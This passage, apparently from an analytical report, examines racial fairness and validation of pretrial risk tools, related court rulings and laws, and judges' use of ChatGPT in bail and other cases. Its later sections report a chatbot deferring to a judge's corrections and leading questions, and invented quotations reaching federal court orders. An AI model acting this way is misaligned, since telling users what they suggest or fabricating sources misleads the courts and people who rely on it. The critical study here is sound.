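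Neither the AUCs nor these regressions compare false positive rates. They are closer to the test Northpointe said COMPAS had passed than to the one ProPublica said it had failed. A PSA scale could pass both kinds of test and still label a larger share of non-reoffenders high risk in a group with a higher base rate. The size of that problem varies by place. In Bernalillo County, Severson and Ferguson found new-arrest rates of 20.9% for Black defendants, 19.6% for Hispanic defendants, 19.5% for white defendants and 15.9% for Native American defendants. Because the first three rates are so close, the criteria conflict much less for those groups than they did in Broward County.

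For missing court and new arrests, Severson and Ferguson found similar AUCs across these four groups. The flag for new violence did worse, particularly for Black defendants:

| Group | AUC of the violence flag | 99% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Native American | 0.626 | 0.561 to 0.692 |
| White | 0.585 | 0.550 to 0.619 |
| Hispanic | 0.556 | 0.530 to 0.582 |
| Black | 0.530 | 0.471 to 0.589 |

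The interval for Black defendants includes 0.5, the value for guessing. Flagged white defendants also had 2.9 times the odds of a new violent charge that unflagged white defendants had, but for Black defendants the ratio was 1.37, with an interval from 0.76 to 2.37, which includes 1, the value for no difference. The data therefore do not show that the flag helps a judge predict whether a Black defendant will face a new violent charge.

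These results don't prove that the flag is useless for Black defendants either. Of the 1,690 Black defendants in the sample, roughly 108 (6.4%) had a new violent charge. With so few cases, the AUC estimate is imprecise, and its interval just includes the AUC for white defendants. Severson and Ferguson found no statistically significant difference between the groups and recommended further research. Until someone does that research, a judge in Bernalillo County has good reason to give the flag little weight when the defendant is Black.

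An audit also requires data on which group each person belongs to. Severson and colleagues could not test for racial bias in their 2025 New Mexico study because race or ethnicity was missing for 64.6% of cases. The records identified only 78 people as Black. At the overall rate, about five of them would have had a new violent charge, far too few to test the flag. By the time of the study, 12 of the state's 13 judicial districts had adopted the PSA. The researchers asked jails and courts to record demographic data in a standard way.

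### When the arrest records are biased

A biased instrument can pass an audit even when the data are complete, because the audit compares scores with recorded arrests rather than with all crimes committed. Suppose two groups each contain 100 people with the same score. In the first group, 40 people commit new crimes and the police catch 30 of them. In the second, 60 commit new crimes and the police again catch 30. The arrest rate is 30% in both groups, so the instrument passes the audit, even though the same score corresponds to a 40% risk of offending in the first group and a 60% risk in the second. The score therefore overstates the risk of the first group, which is more heavily policed, relative to the second.

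This could matter a lot because the police solve only a minority of crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015, when police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. The problem affects failure to appear less, since the court records who misses a hearing.

The direction of the bias is hard to establish. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, where police go looking for offenders. For violent crime, the paper examines about 3.5 million incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender. Within a given state, arrest rates for murder and rape were similar for Black and white offenders, while those for assault and robbery were generally higher for white offenders.

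Police forces that dealt with larger shares of Black offenders made arrests in fewer cases, which largely accounts for that pattern. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into less serious violence against Black victims, and that communities with a history of over-policing may be less willing to cooperate. If so, arrest data could overstate the relative risk of Black defendants for drug offences and understate it for assault. No single correction would then make a broad measure such as "any new arrest" fair. The study covers only crimes known to the police, so it doesn't show how often people in each group commit crimes that go unreported.

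Researchers can test how much their conclusions depend on the arrest data. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) does this for COMPAS and for an instrument based on Pennsylvania data. The method adds an assumed amount of racial bias to the arrest records and recalculates the fairness measures. An auditor can then see how much hidden bias it would take to change a finding, even without knowing the actual amount.

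Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that if rearrest data exaggerate racial differences, forcing error rates to be equal may bring predictions closer to actual offending by reducing those differences. Many researchers hold that this constraint makes predictions less accurate, so that courts would release more people who go on to commit crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai respond that this loss of accuracy is measured against rearrest. They also report that common statistical models trained on the Broward data made the racial bias in the data worse.

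The logic is sound, but the conclusion depends on how biased the arrests are, and Fogliato and colleagues show that this bias varies by offence and place. The result about worsening bias is also weaker evidence about COMPAS itself than the article implies. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai call the Broward data COMPAS's training data, but ProPublica assembled the file from scores that COMPAS had already produced. Models trained on that file may not behave like Northpointe's own formula.

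Some reformers abandoned the instruments because the records behind them were biased. In its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2020), the Pretrial Justice Institute withdrew its support for all risk instruments, "regardless of their science, brand, or age". It argued that the instruments draw on data shaped by structural racism and that using them deepens the inequality. It had always opposed using them to decide on detention, and it now also opposed using them to set conditions such as curfews or electronic monitoring. The institute had expected the instruments to reduce both jail populations and racial disparities. It acknowledged that some places had released many more people, but said that many had not and that the disparities had persisted in both groups.

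*The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021) is the main reply to critics of these instruments. It is based on an open letter endorsed by 19 other scholars, including DeMichele. Desmarais and colleagues accept that official records contain racial bias, but argue that a judge without an instrument reads the same records, as the law usually requires, and gives them weights that nobody can inspect. An instrument's weights are visible, so researchers can find a biased factor and change it. They also argue that critics can show that instruments make disparities worse only by comparing decisions made with and without them, not by pointing to a racial gap in scores.

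This is a strong argument against removing the instruments and changing nothing else, at least where the weights are public. But the institute also proposed more citations in place of arrests, full detention hearings for a limited number of serious charges, and help with obstacles such as transport and medical treatment. If a jurisdiction did all this, far fewer decisions would depend on forecasts of any kind.

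Desmarais and colleagues' reply to ProPublica is weaker. They point out that studies of other instruments do not consistently reproduce its results, and that some found better predictions for people of colour. But ProPublica also found that COMPAS ranked Black and white defendants almost equally well (62.3% and 62.5% on a measure similar to the AUC). Its complaint was about false positives, which can differ widely between groups even when the ranking is equally good.

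Desmarais and colleagues also recommend testing instruments against outcomes other than arrest, such as filed charges, convictions and people's own reports of their crimes. Using charges or convictions would exclude some mistaken arrests, but both usually begin with an arrest and so miss the same undetected crimes. Self-reports could reveal those crimes, though defendants with a pending case have a reason not to admit to them.

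## Validation and disclosure duties for risk instruments

Researchers can find and correct a biased factor, as Desmarais and colleagues hope, only if someone publishes the instrument's weights and pays for the tests. Courts and legislatures began to impose such duties after many courts had adopted risk scores, and a court's obligations still depend heavily on its jurisdiction.

### A secret formula at sentencing

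Wisconsin prosecutors believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. As the Wisconsin Supreme Court recounts in *State v. Loomis* (2016), the presentence report included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation and sent Loomis to prison.

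Loomis argued that due process entitled him to a sentence based on accurate information. He could not check the accuracy of his COMPAS scores because Northpointe treated the weights as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court answered that he could at least check the inputs, which came from his own answers and from public records. It held that a judge may consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether a defendant can be supervised safely in the community. The court upheld the sentence because the trial judge had given independent reasons for it.

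The court also required a written warning in every presentence report that contains a COMPAS score. The warning must state that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups and cannot identify a particular high-risk individual, and that some studies suggest they rate minority defendants as high risk disproportionately often. It must also state that nobody had validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population, and that its developers meant it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole. According to ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016), the ruling cited the organisation's investigation of COMPAS, published weeks earlier.

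### Whether warnings change anything

Critics of *Loomis* say that a warning of this kind changes little, and the case gives them some support. The warning lists weaknesses without giving their size, so a judge who reads that some studies found racial disparities cannot tell whether to discount a high score slightly or ignore it. Even the justices struggled to understand the tool, and a busy trial judge is unlikely to understand it better. Justice Abrahamson, concurring in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, recalled that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and had received few answers.

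The limits on use are hard to enforce too. Loomis's trial judge cited the scores at sentencing but later said the sentence would have been the same without them, and the higher court accepted this. Any judge can say the same, and a defendant has almost no way to prove otherwise. Abrahamson wanted judges to explain on the record how they had reasoned about the tool. That would at least give an appeal court something to examine, though a judge could write the explanation after deciding the sentence.

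The warning still has some value, because a defence lawyer can point to the lack of a Wisconsin study in open court, and the state then has to justify relying on the score. A warning that gave local failure rates for each score would help more, but it would require a local study, which *Loomis* did not order. *Loomis* also did not require courts to record how sentences compared with scores, which could help show whether the warnings have any effect.

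### A duty to find out

The Supreme Court of Canada went further on testing two years later, in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, challenged five tools that the federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending, arguing that nobody had shown them to be valid for Indigenous prisoners. The tools' results could affect a prisoner's security level and chances of parole.

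A Canadian statute requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is as accurate as possible. In Ewert v. Canada (2018), a majority of the Supreme Court held that this duty covers the results of risk tools. It found that the service had breached the duty because it had known for years of concerns that its tools might be less accurate for Indigenous prisoners, yet kept using them without researching whether this was so. Two judges disagreed on this point, reading the statute as a rule about keeping accurate records. The court dismissed Ewert's constitutional claims for lack of evidence.

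*Loomis* treated the lack of a local study as a reason to warn the judge, whereas *Ewert* held that the failure to investigate was itself unlawful, even though Ewert had not proved that the tools overstated the risk of Indigenous prisoners. This matters because prisoners can seldom produce such proof, since the prison service holds the records and only it can easily run the study. The court told the service to find out whether the tools were less accurate for Indigenous prisoners and, depending on the answer, to change them or stop using them. The ruling interprets a statute about federal prisons, so it does not bind Canadian judges who use scores at bail or sentencing.

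### Yearly reviews of a federal prison tool

In December 2018 the US Congress passed the First Step Act, which required a risk tool for federal prisoners and made testing it a legal duty. The Department of Justice developed a tool called PATTERN. Prison staff use it after sentencing, so it does not advise judges, but it can affect how long someone stays in prison. According to *Federal Prisons*, a 2026 audit by Congress's watchdog agency, GAO, eligible prisoners earn ten days of credit for every 30 days, which can bring forward their release or their move to home confinement. Those who stay at minimum or low risk earn five more days, while those at medium or high risk must petition the warden before the credits count.

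The Act requires the Attorney General to review and validate the tool every year and publish the results. The first review, in January 2021, found mistakes in how the developers had scored, coded and specified the risk factors, so the department rebuilt it.

The fourth review is the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). It followed 40,293 people who left federal custody in the 2019 fiscal year. AUCs for the whole sample ran from 0.745 to 0.776, higher than those of the PSA, although PATTERN predicts different outcomes for a different population. The table gives results for men on the general scale, which predicts any new arrest or return to federal custody within three years. "High risk" in the table combines PATTERN's medium and high levels.

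| | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of high-risk men who reoffended | 72% | 66% | 66% | 83% | 67% |
| False positive rate | 19% | 41% | 23% | 41% | 12% |
| False negative rate | 37% | 23% | 39% | 25% | 37% |

Among men who did not reoffend, PATTERN rated Black men high-risk more than twice as often as white men. Some of that gap follows from different base rates, since 50% of Black men and 43% of white men reoffended. But PATTERN is also miscalibrated across racial groups. Compared with white men with the same score, Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely to reoffend, and Native American men were 12.5 points more likely. On the violence scale, Black men were instead 4.9 points more likely than white men with the same score to have a new violent arrest.

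The department has known about the problem for years but has not solved it. The National Institute of Justice reports that earlier reviews had found the same kind of racial gap on the general scale, and that the gap had grown for Black men and women. The department has adjusted the cutoffs between risk levels, which reduced the racial impact. Researchers are also exploring whether they can use reconvictions instead of rearrests, but GAO judged it too soon to tell.

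The reviews have also fallen behind a yearly schedule. The Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* lists them under January 2021, December 2021, March 2023 and August 2024. GAO treats this as annual validation "as required", but the last two gaps were 15 and 17 months. In January 2026, the August 2024 review was still the latest. A separate duty to report to Congress each year on the whole Act expired in 2025.

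### Openness without testing in Idaho

Idaho became the first state to pass a law specifically on the transparency of pretrial risk tools, according to *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre Trial Risk Assessments* (2019) by EPIC, a privacy group that had campaigned for such rules. Under the Idaho Legislature's *Pretrial risk assessment tools*, the public may inspect, audit and test all the documents and data that the developers used to build or validate a tool. A defendant may review every calculation behind their own score, and nobody may use trade secrecy to keep the development and validation records out of a court case. A defendant with Loomis's complaint would win under this law if the score had come up at a bail hearing, but the law does not cover sentencing.

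The bill the Idaho Legislature (2019) first considered would also have required the state or county to validate a tool as "free of bias" before using it, and to post the report online. The statute includes neither duty, so an Idaho county can use an untested instrument as long as its records are open. But the original wording would have been hard to apply, because a court would have had to decide which of the conflicting definitions of fairness "free of bias" meant.

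### California's SB 36, duty by duty

Later in 2019, California required both testing and publication. The California Legislature's *Pretrial release* (2019), usually called SB 36, applies mainly to pretrial services agencies, which it defines as local public bodies that choose to assess defendants' risk and pass the results to a court. In most counties, this agency is the probation department. The duties to test and publish do not apply to judges, regardless of what they consult on their own.

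An agency must validate its tool at least once every three years. To do so, it must measure how accurately and reliably the tool predicts missed court dates and new offences before the case ends, as well as any disparate effect or bias by gender, race or ethnicity. It must use its own most recent data or, if it has none available, data from a similar place in California. An earlier draft of the California legislation would have required validation every six months, which would have left small counties with very few finished cases to study each time.

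Both parts of the definition require measurement, but neither sets a standard the results must meet. An agency whose tool had an AUC of 0.55 and a large racial gap would comply once it had measured and published both. The law also doesn't specify a measure of bias, so an agency could report calibration for each race and leave out false positive rates.

In California, each agency must publish its pretrial tool's items, how staff score them, the weight each one carries, and every validation study. It must also choose a tool that allows it to publish all this. That effectively rules out an instrument whose vendor keeps the weights secret, so a California agency could not lawfully choose a pretrial tool on the terms that Wisconsin accepted for COMPAS.

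The Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts, must keep a list of the agencies that comply and publish a yearly report. The report has to show release rates, court attendance and new charges, the tool's accuracy by gender, race and offence, and how often judges' decisions to release or detain differ from the recommendation. The law does not penalise an agency that skips validation or stop a judge from relying on that agency's scores.

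### What California has managed to report

SB 36 exempts agencies outside state-funded programmes from its reporting duties unless the state provides enough money. According to the Judicial Council of California's *SB 36* (2024), only the 17 courts in an earlier pilot programme, out of 58 in the state, had the systems to supply the data. Four of those had dropped out of detailed reporting by January 2023, and Los Angeles paused that month while the county replaced its computer systems. The law calls for figures by ZIP code, but about 66% of cases had no ZIP code recorded.

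The figures on judges' departures from recommendations cover only 12 counties, because elsewhere the agency passes on the score without a recommendation or the data are missing. They also count release on a promise to return and release with monitoring as the same outcome. If the agency recommends simple release and the judge adds a GPS ankle monitor, the table counts this as agreement. This grouping follows the wording of SB 36, which refers only to release and detention, but it leaves out many of the decisions that a score is most likely to influence.

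The Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release* provides validation studies of four tools, based on the pilot counties. Calaveras County Probation's *SB 36 Pretrial Release* meets the department's duty to publish by linking to the council's website. Calaveras was a pilot county, so its own cases could contribute to the research, but many other counties were not pilots. The Judicial Council of California's *Report to the Legislature* (2026) finds that all 58 courts now use a risk tool, and that 37 counties use the PSA or are moving to it. Only nine of the 17 pilot counties used the PSA. Unless the other 28 of those 37 counties have run their own studies, they are relying on evidence from elsewhere in the state, and failure rates at the same score can differ widely between places.

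Some counties may never have enough cases for a useful validation study. The Judicial Council of California had known outcomes for only 17 people assessed with one version of a Virginia tool, and it published no results on how well that version predicted outcomes.

By mid-2025, 33 courts were sending the Judicial Council of California all the data it requires under a separate funding programme. This is progress, but a court can send complete data about a tool that nobody has validated locally. The council expected the programme's yearly funding to fall from about $70 million to $49 million by the 2026–27 fiscal year, and some courts planned to cut back on reviewing cases before the first hearing.

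Other legislatures have chosen lighter rules. A 2025 Virginia statute on AI-based tools in criminal justice requires a human to make every decision about detention, sentence or parole, and lets the parties challenge a tool's recommendation. It does not require anyone to test the tool. A judge's chatbot would compare badly with an instrument that fully met SB 36, but few instruments have had to meet it.

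## How judges have openly consulted chatbots

Evidence of how judges use chatbots comes mostly from surveys and from judges who chose to publish their questions. By contrast, California's courts must report how often judges depart from a risk instrument's recommendation.

### How common the use is

In December 2025, Jaitley and colleagues emailed a questionnaire to 502 judges chosen at random from 1,738 US federal judges, and 112 answered. Just over 60% of them had used at least one of 12 listed AI tools in their work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. They preferred products made for lawyers. About 38% had used the AI research features of Westlaw, a legal database, while 29% had used ChatGPT. Only five judges used ChatGPT weekly, and none used it daily.

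Legal research was the most common task, at 30%, followed by reviewing documents, at 15.5%. Few judges used AI to draft (1.8%) or edit (2.7%) documents filed in cases, such as rulings. Five judges said they used it to inform decisions and two to make them. The questionnaire didn't define either phrase and had no questions about bail or risk, so it's unclear which decisions these seven answers refer to or how the judges used AI in them.

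A third of the judges allowed their staff to use AI, including 7.4% who encouraged it. Another 20.4% formally prohibited it, 17.6% discouraged it, and 24.1% had no official policy. These categories are loose. One judge who "formally prohibited" AI let clerks use Westlaw's AI for research, and one who encouraged AI barred its use for writing orders, opinions or communications.

Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* quotes Daniel Linna, who co-led the research, as saying that it was, to the team's knowledge, the first such study to use a random sample of federal judges. A random sample is better than a poll of volunteers, but 390 of the chosen judges did not reply. The stated margin of error, about nine percentage points either way, covers only chance variation in who was sampled. The true share of the sample that had used AI could be anywhere from 14%,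 if none of the judges who didn't reply had ever used it, to 91%, if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey can't show where in that range the true share falls.

The answers are also somewhat unreliable. Fifteen judges reported using a listed tool, then said in another answer that they didn't use AI in their work. Several did not know what their clerks did. Only 32 of the respondents were magistrate judges, who conduct most federal detention hearings. The survey left out state judges, who make most American bail decisions.

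### Two bail orders from March 2023

In the last week of March 2023, a judge in India and another in Pakistan each consulted ChatGPT while deciding a bail application and included its answers in their orders.

Justice Anoop Chitkara of the Punjab and Haryana High Court had to decide whether to grant bail to Jaswinder Singh, who was accused of joining an attack on two unarmed men that killed one of them. According to Verdictum's *Punjab & Haryana HC Turns To AI ChatGPT To Assess Bail Jurisprudence*, Chitkara asked ChatGPT, "What is the jurisprudence on bail when the assailants assaulted with cruelty?" ChatGPT replied that the answer depended on the circumstances and the local law. It said judges might consider people charged with cruel violence dangerous or likely to flee, and so refuse bail or set it very high, but might still release someone who posed neither risk.

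Chitkara refused bail, citing the cruelty of the attack, the evidence and two earlier attempted-murder cases against Singh. The Leaflet's *Bail to a person accused of cruel death?* reports that the question to ChatGPT appears under the order's heading "Post-Reasoning", and that Chitkara asked it "to further assess the worldwide view". He added that the passage expressed no opinion on the merits and that the trial court should not refer to it.

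The answer probably did not affect the result, because it would have fitted release just as well. It was also a poor guide to the worldwide view, since it named no country, statute or case. The question did not mention India or Singh, and it described people awaiting trial as "assailants" who had "assaulted", which the trial had yet to establish.

Judge Muhammad Amir Munir, in the Pakistani town of Phalia, went much further when he used ChatGPT in a bail case. A boy of about 13, accused of kidnapping a nine-year-old boy and trying to rape him at gunpoint, had asked for pre-arrest bail, which protects a suspect from arrest. Many reports of the case were wrong. Soch Fact Check traced posts and news stories claiming that ChatGPT had decided a contract dispute. Munir also used the chatbot in a civil case, probably the petrol-pump dispute that the International Bar Association's *AI in Pakistani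 courts of law* describes, but that was a separate case.

In *The State Versus AM* (2023), Munir gave ten reasons for granting bail, including the boy's age and clean record, an unexplained delay in reporting the incident, and a quarrel between the two families. He then set out a conversation in which he asked GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, 19 questions. He wrote that his decision was "not based on the answers" and that he wanted to test what the software could do for courts.

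Munir had to correct the chatbot on the law three times. It cited the wrong section of Pakistan's juvenile justice statute, gave an outdated age for criminal responsibility, and discussed pre-arrest bail under the wrong provision of the criminal procedure code. Each time it apologised or thanked him and agreed. When he told it that section 6, not section 12, dealt with bail for juveniles, it repeated much the same rule under the new number. It seems to have agreed with him more than it corrected its account of the law. A judge who knew the statute less well would have had no reason to object to its answers.

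In the unnumbered question, Munir asked for help in deciding bail. He told the chatbot that the boy was not a flight risk and that there was no chance he would repeat the offence or tamper with evidence. It replied that it couldn't make the decision, but that a court might be inclined to grant bail with conditions. This is the closest either bail case came to using a chatbot as a risk instrument, but Munir had supplied the forecast himself. He later asked for the benefits of refusing bail, and the chatbot gave several, including public safety. When he asked which course was best, it said this depended on the facts.

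Munir nevertheless called the answers impressive and based on "correct appreciation of the settled law". He looked forward to judges asking chatbots about a case and then considering whether the answers needed human input or were "in themselves sufficient" to become the court's order. His transcript is a good argument against that, because he accepted the legal answers only after correcting them.

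### The Colombian case

The most thoroughly reviewed case of a judge using a chatbot comes from Colombia. A mother used a *tutela*, a fast procedure for protecting constitutional rights, to ask the courts to exempt her autistic son from charges for his therapy and to make his health insurer pay for transport. She won, the insurer appealed, and on 30 January 2023 Judge Juan Manuel Padilla in Cartagena upheld the ruling. His judgment included four questions to ChatGPT and its answers.

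Padilla asked the chatbot whether an autistic child was exempt from the fees, whether courts should grant a *tutela* in such cases, whether the fee was a barrier to health care, and whether the Constitutional Court had ruled favourably in similar cases. All four answers supported the ruling, although the second included a warning that every case was different. The chatbot answered the first question with an unqualified yes and cited Law 1753 of 2015. The Constitutional Court later agreed that the child was exempt, but relied on two other laws and a decree. The chatbot also answered yes to the fourth question, but named no decisions.

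According to Courthouse News' *Colombian judge uses ChatGPT in ruling*, Padilla defended the chatbot by saying that it does work a secretary used to do, and that judges who ask it questions do not stop being "thinking beings". Juan David Gutiérrez, an expert on AI regulation at Rosario University, asked ChatGPT the same questions as Padilla and got different responses. He said Padilla's use of it was neither responsible nor ethical.

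The Constitutional Court took up the case, heard testimony from Padilla and had its own staff repeat the questions in March 2024. One staff member introduced herself to ChatGPT as a labour judge and another as a law student. *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (Corte Constitucional, 2024) reproduces the results. The table summarises the answers they received beside those Padilla received.

| Question | Padilla, January 2023 | "Labour judge", March 2024 | "Law student", March 2024 |
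|---|---|---|---|
| Is the child exempt from the fees? | Yes | May depend on the disability and the family's finances | May depend on the service, the insurance scheme and other factors |
| Should courts grant the claim? | Probably, if the fees harm the child's right to health | Possibly, if the fees obstruct treatment | Depends on the judge's view of the law and evidence |
| Is the fee a barrier to care? | Yes, in some cases | In principle no, but it could be if the burden is excessive | It could be, with three arguments in favour |
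| Has the Constitutional Court ruled favourably in similar cases? | Yes | Yes | It has protected disabled people's rights, and some rulings may have covered these fees |

A judge who received the March 2024 answers would have had much weaker support for the same ruling. On the third question, the answers for the "judge" and the "student" started from different positions. But each question appears only once in each conversation, so the table can't show whether the introductions or chance caused the differences.

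The Corte Constitucional held that Padilla had not violated due process. In his written judgment, he stated his position, the constitutional rules and the relevant precedent, and resolved the case, before turning to ChatGPT. He testified that he had worked in the same order. The court found that he had protected the family's privacy by leaving personal details out of his questions but had not fully met the requirements of transparency and responsibility.

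In the judgment, the court tells Colombian judges and court staff to follow twelve principles, including verification, human control, equality and the suitability of the tool. Under these principles, a judge must disclose the use of AI, explain its role in the decision, check the information and identify its legal sources. Before using a tool, the judge must also know who developed it, how it works, what its limits are and what the company does with the data. A human judge must still weigh the evidence. The court noted that judges' use of AI had come to light only when they declared it, so there may have been more.

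It also ordered the judiciary's governing council to issue guidelines within four months and circulate the judgment to every court. The Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024) responded to the second order with a plain-language guide.

Under these conditions, a judge who openly uses a chatbot must do much more than paste a transcript into a ruling. But the court did not require judges to test a tool by asking it the same question several times, although its own staff had just shown how much the answers could differ.

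### Newsom's defence

Judge Kevin Newsom of the US Eleventh Circuit has made the most developed case for openly consulting chatbots, though only about the meaning of words. The University of Melbourne's *Chatbot of the Common People* recounts that in the *Snell* trampoline case, he considered relying on his gut feeling but did not find it a sound legal basis. He used ChatGPT instead and spent roughly two-thirds of his separate opinion justifying that choice.

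Openness strengthens his argument that language models capture how ordinary people use words. When a judge prints the question and the chatbot's answer, the parties can repeat the exercise and object, but they have nothing to test if the judge relies on instinct.

Newsom returned to the subject later in 2024 in *United States v. Deleon*, a sentencing appeal. The issue was whether a robber who pointed a gun at a cashier had "physically restrained" him, which would increase the recommended sentence. Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each for the ordinary meaning of the phrase. The thirty answers differed in length and wording but largely agreed. He found the small differences reassuring, because people would also word their answers to the same question differently.

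Repeating the question is clearly better than asking once, but it only tests whether the answers are stable, and a model can be consistently wrong. Answers from three chatbots are also not independent, since their developers trained them on much of the same text.

The argument also doesn't carry over to bail. Text that people have written is direct evidence of how they use "landscaping", but it doesn't show what a particular defendant will do next month. Slight differences among thirty definitions may reflect real differences in usage, but a judge given thirty different estimates of one defendant's risk would have to choose among them.

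### Why the same question gets different answers

A defendant's Public Safety Assessment score changes only if the recorded facts or the scoring rules change, but a chatbot's answer can change for several other reasons. A reader can identify only some of those reasons from a printed question and answer.

The most visible problem is how the judges worded their questions. Padilla asked whether the Constitutional Court had made favourable decisions, but did not ask about unfavourable ones. Munir asked for the benefits of refusing bail and received a list of benefits. Developers train chatbots to be helpful, which also tends to make them go along with what a question suggests. One federal judge surveyed by Jaitley and colleagues worried about this inclination to "please" the person asking.

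Even identical wording can produce different answers, because the model selects its words partly at random. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of starting its reply to Padilla's first question with "Yes" and a 30% chance of starting with "It depends". Two judges who typed the same question would get different openings 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Each word the model selects depends on the words before it, so a chance difference in the opening can lead to a different conclusion. Developers can reduce this randomness, but ordinary chat products rarely let users do so.

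Companies usually also give the model hidden instructions, placed before the judge's question, about matters such as tone, safety and when to recommend a professional. ChatGPT repeatedly advised Munir, a judge, to consult a qualified legal professional. That advice could have come from hidden instructions or from training, and it is impossible to tell which from the transcript.

Earlier messages can affect a chatbot's answer because the model normally processes them along with the new one. Before Munir asked for help with the decision, he had made two corrections and asked about therapeutic principles for juveniles in the same conversation. The court's "law student" had likewise mentioned a research project on fees for disabled children before asking Padilla's questions. Some products also carry over details from past conversations, so two judges who each open a new chat may still start with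 different context.

Finally, the model changes over time. Padilla used ChatGPT 3.5 in January 2023, and OpenAI had updated its product repeatedly by the time the court's staff tried his questions 14 months later. Products that search the web can find cases that Munir's chatbot, according to its output, could not access, but their answers may also change with the search results.

These causes operate together, so a single repetition is hard to interpret. Gutiérrez got different answers, which proves that Padilla's were not the only ones available but does not show why. Finding the reason would require asking the question many times with the model, instructions and conversation held fixed, then changing one thing at a time. A judge who wants others to be able to check an answer therefore needs to record the product, the model version, the date, the settings and the whole conversation. Even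 then, the hidden instructions may be unavailable.

### Whether "I had already decided" can be checked

Padilla and Munir both said that they had reached their decisions before consulting ChatGPT, and the heading of Chitkara's passage implies the same. Colombia's Corte Constitucional upheld the validity of Padilla's ruling on the ground that the decision came first.

Giammalva Bonfigli (2026), in *Copiar y pegar*, objects that this test depends on the judge's own word. If a ruling is safe whenever the judge decided first, any judge can claim to have done so. Disclosure is evidence of good faith, but it does not show that the judge decided first. The layout of a judgment is also weak evidence, since judges can write its parts in any order. The trial judge in *Loomis* made a similar claim about the COMPAS scores, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted it.

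A judge who consults a chatbot only after reaching a provisional view may still be influenced by it. A fluent answer that agrees with the judge may make the judge more confident and less likely to keep looking for objections. If the answer could have changed the judge's mind, it was part of the decision, even if it changed nothing. Published cases can't show how often chatbots influence judges, because judges may be less willing to publish an answer that contradicts their ruling.

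An Argentine court annulled a robbery conviction after finding a chatbot's leftover message in the judgment, but the province's highest court reversed the annulment in March 2026. The highest court held that appeal judges review the reasons a judgment gives, not the private process that produced them. This approach can work when the reasons are sound and complete, since a higher court can assess them regardless of who or what wrote the first draft. It works less well for bail, where the reasons are often brief and the decision depends on a forecast.

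Giammalva Bonfigli proposes that judges keep a record of the tool, the questions and the answers, tell the parties about it, and formally take responsibility for the text. This record can't reconstruct a judge's thinking, but together with a dated draft of the ruling, it could show whether the reasons existed before the conversation and what changed afterwards. Munir kept his original conversation on file, which is one of the two documents needed for that comparison.

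## How chatbot errors reached signed court orders

Munir, Padilla and Chitkara chose to publish what they had asked ChatGPT. In the cases below, nobody told the parties that anyone had used a chatbot, and suspicion arose only because the court's papers contained visible errors. The two best-documented cases come from American federal courts in the summer of 2025. Both were civil lawsuits, but federal district judges and their staff also write orders in criminal cases.

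### False quotations in New Jersey

In an opinion of 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals refused to dismiss a securities lawsuit over the drug company CorMedix. On 22 July the defendants' lawyers sent him a list of mistakes in the opinion, which Senator Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, later repeated in a letter. According to Grassley (2025), the opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that nobody had alleged they made, including that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". It also attributed quotations to earlier decisions that do not contain them, and said judges had refused to dismiss certain cases that they had dismissed. The last mistake is especially serious because it made precedents that supported the defendants appear to count against them.

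In a short order the next day, Neals withdrew the opinion and said the court had entered it in error. He issued a new opinion on 19 August, again refusing to dismiss the case, so the mistakes did not change the result.

Neals (2025) explained in October that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. Neals and the intern's law school had both banned this, but Neals had told his staff about his ban only in conversation. Drafts in his chambers normally go through several reviews, including a check with citation software, but this early draft went onto the docket, the court's public record of the case, without any of them. Neals attributes this to human error but does not explain who posted the draft or why.

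Research with a chatbot could easily produce the false quotations from earlier cases. But Neals does not explain how the draft came to include two statements falsely attributed to the defendants, which concern the facts of the lawsuit. He calls the episode "unforeseeable", although he already had a rule against this use of AI.

### People who were not in the case in Mississippi

On 20 July 2025 Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law that prohibits diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools. In a separate letter to Wingate, Grassley (2025) recounts that the order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties, misquoted the statute and made factual claims that the record did not support. The order also relied on sworn written declarations from four people who appear nowhere in the case.

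The state's lawyers pointed this out within days. Wingate replaced the order on 23 July and removed the original from the public docket. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* describes the replacement as backdated. The state asked him to preserve the original and clarify what had happened, but he refused, calling the mistakes "clerical" and saying no further explanation was warranted. Grassley contrasted this with another case assigned to Wingate, in which the court had ordered a lawyer to explain under oath how a brief came to cite nonexistent authorities.

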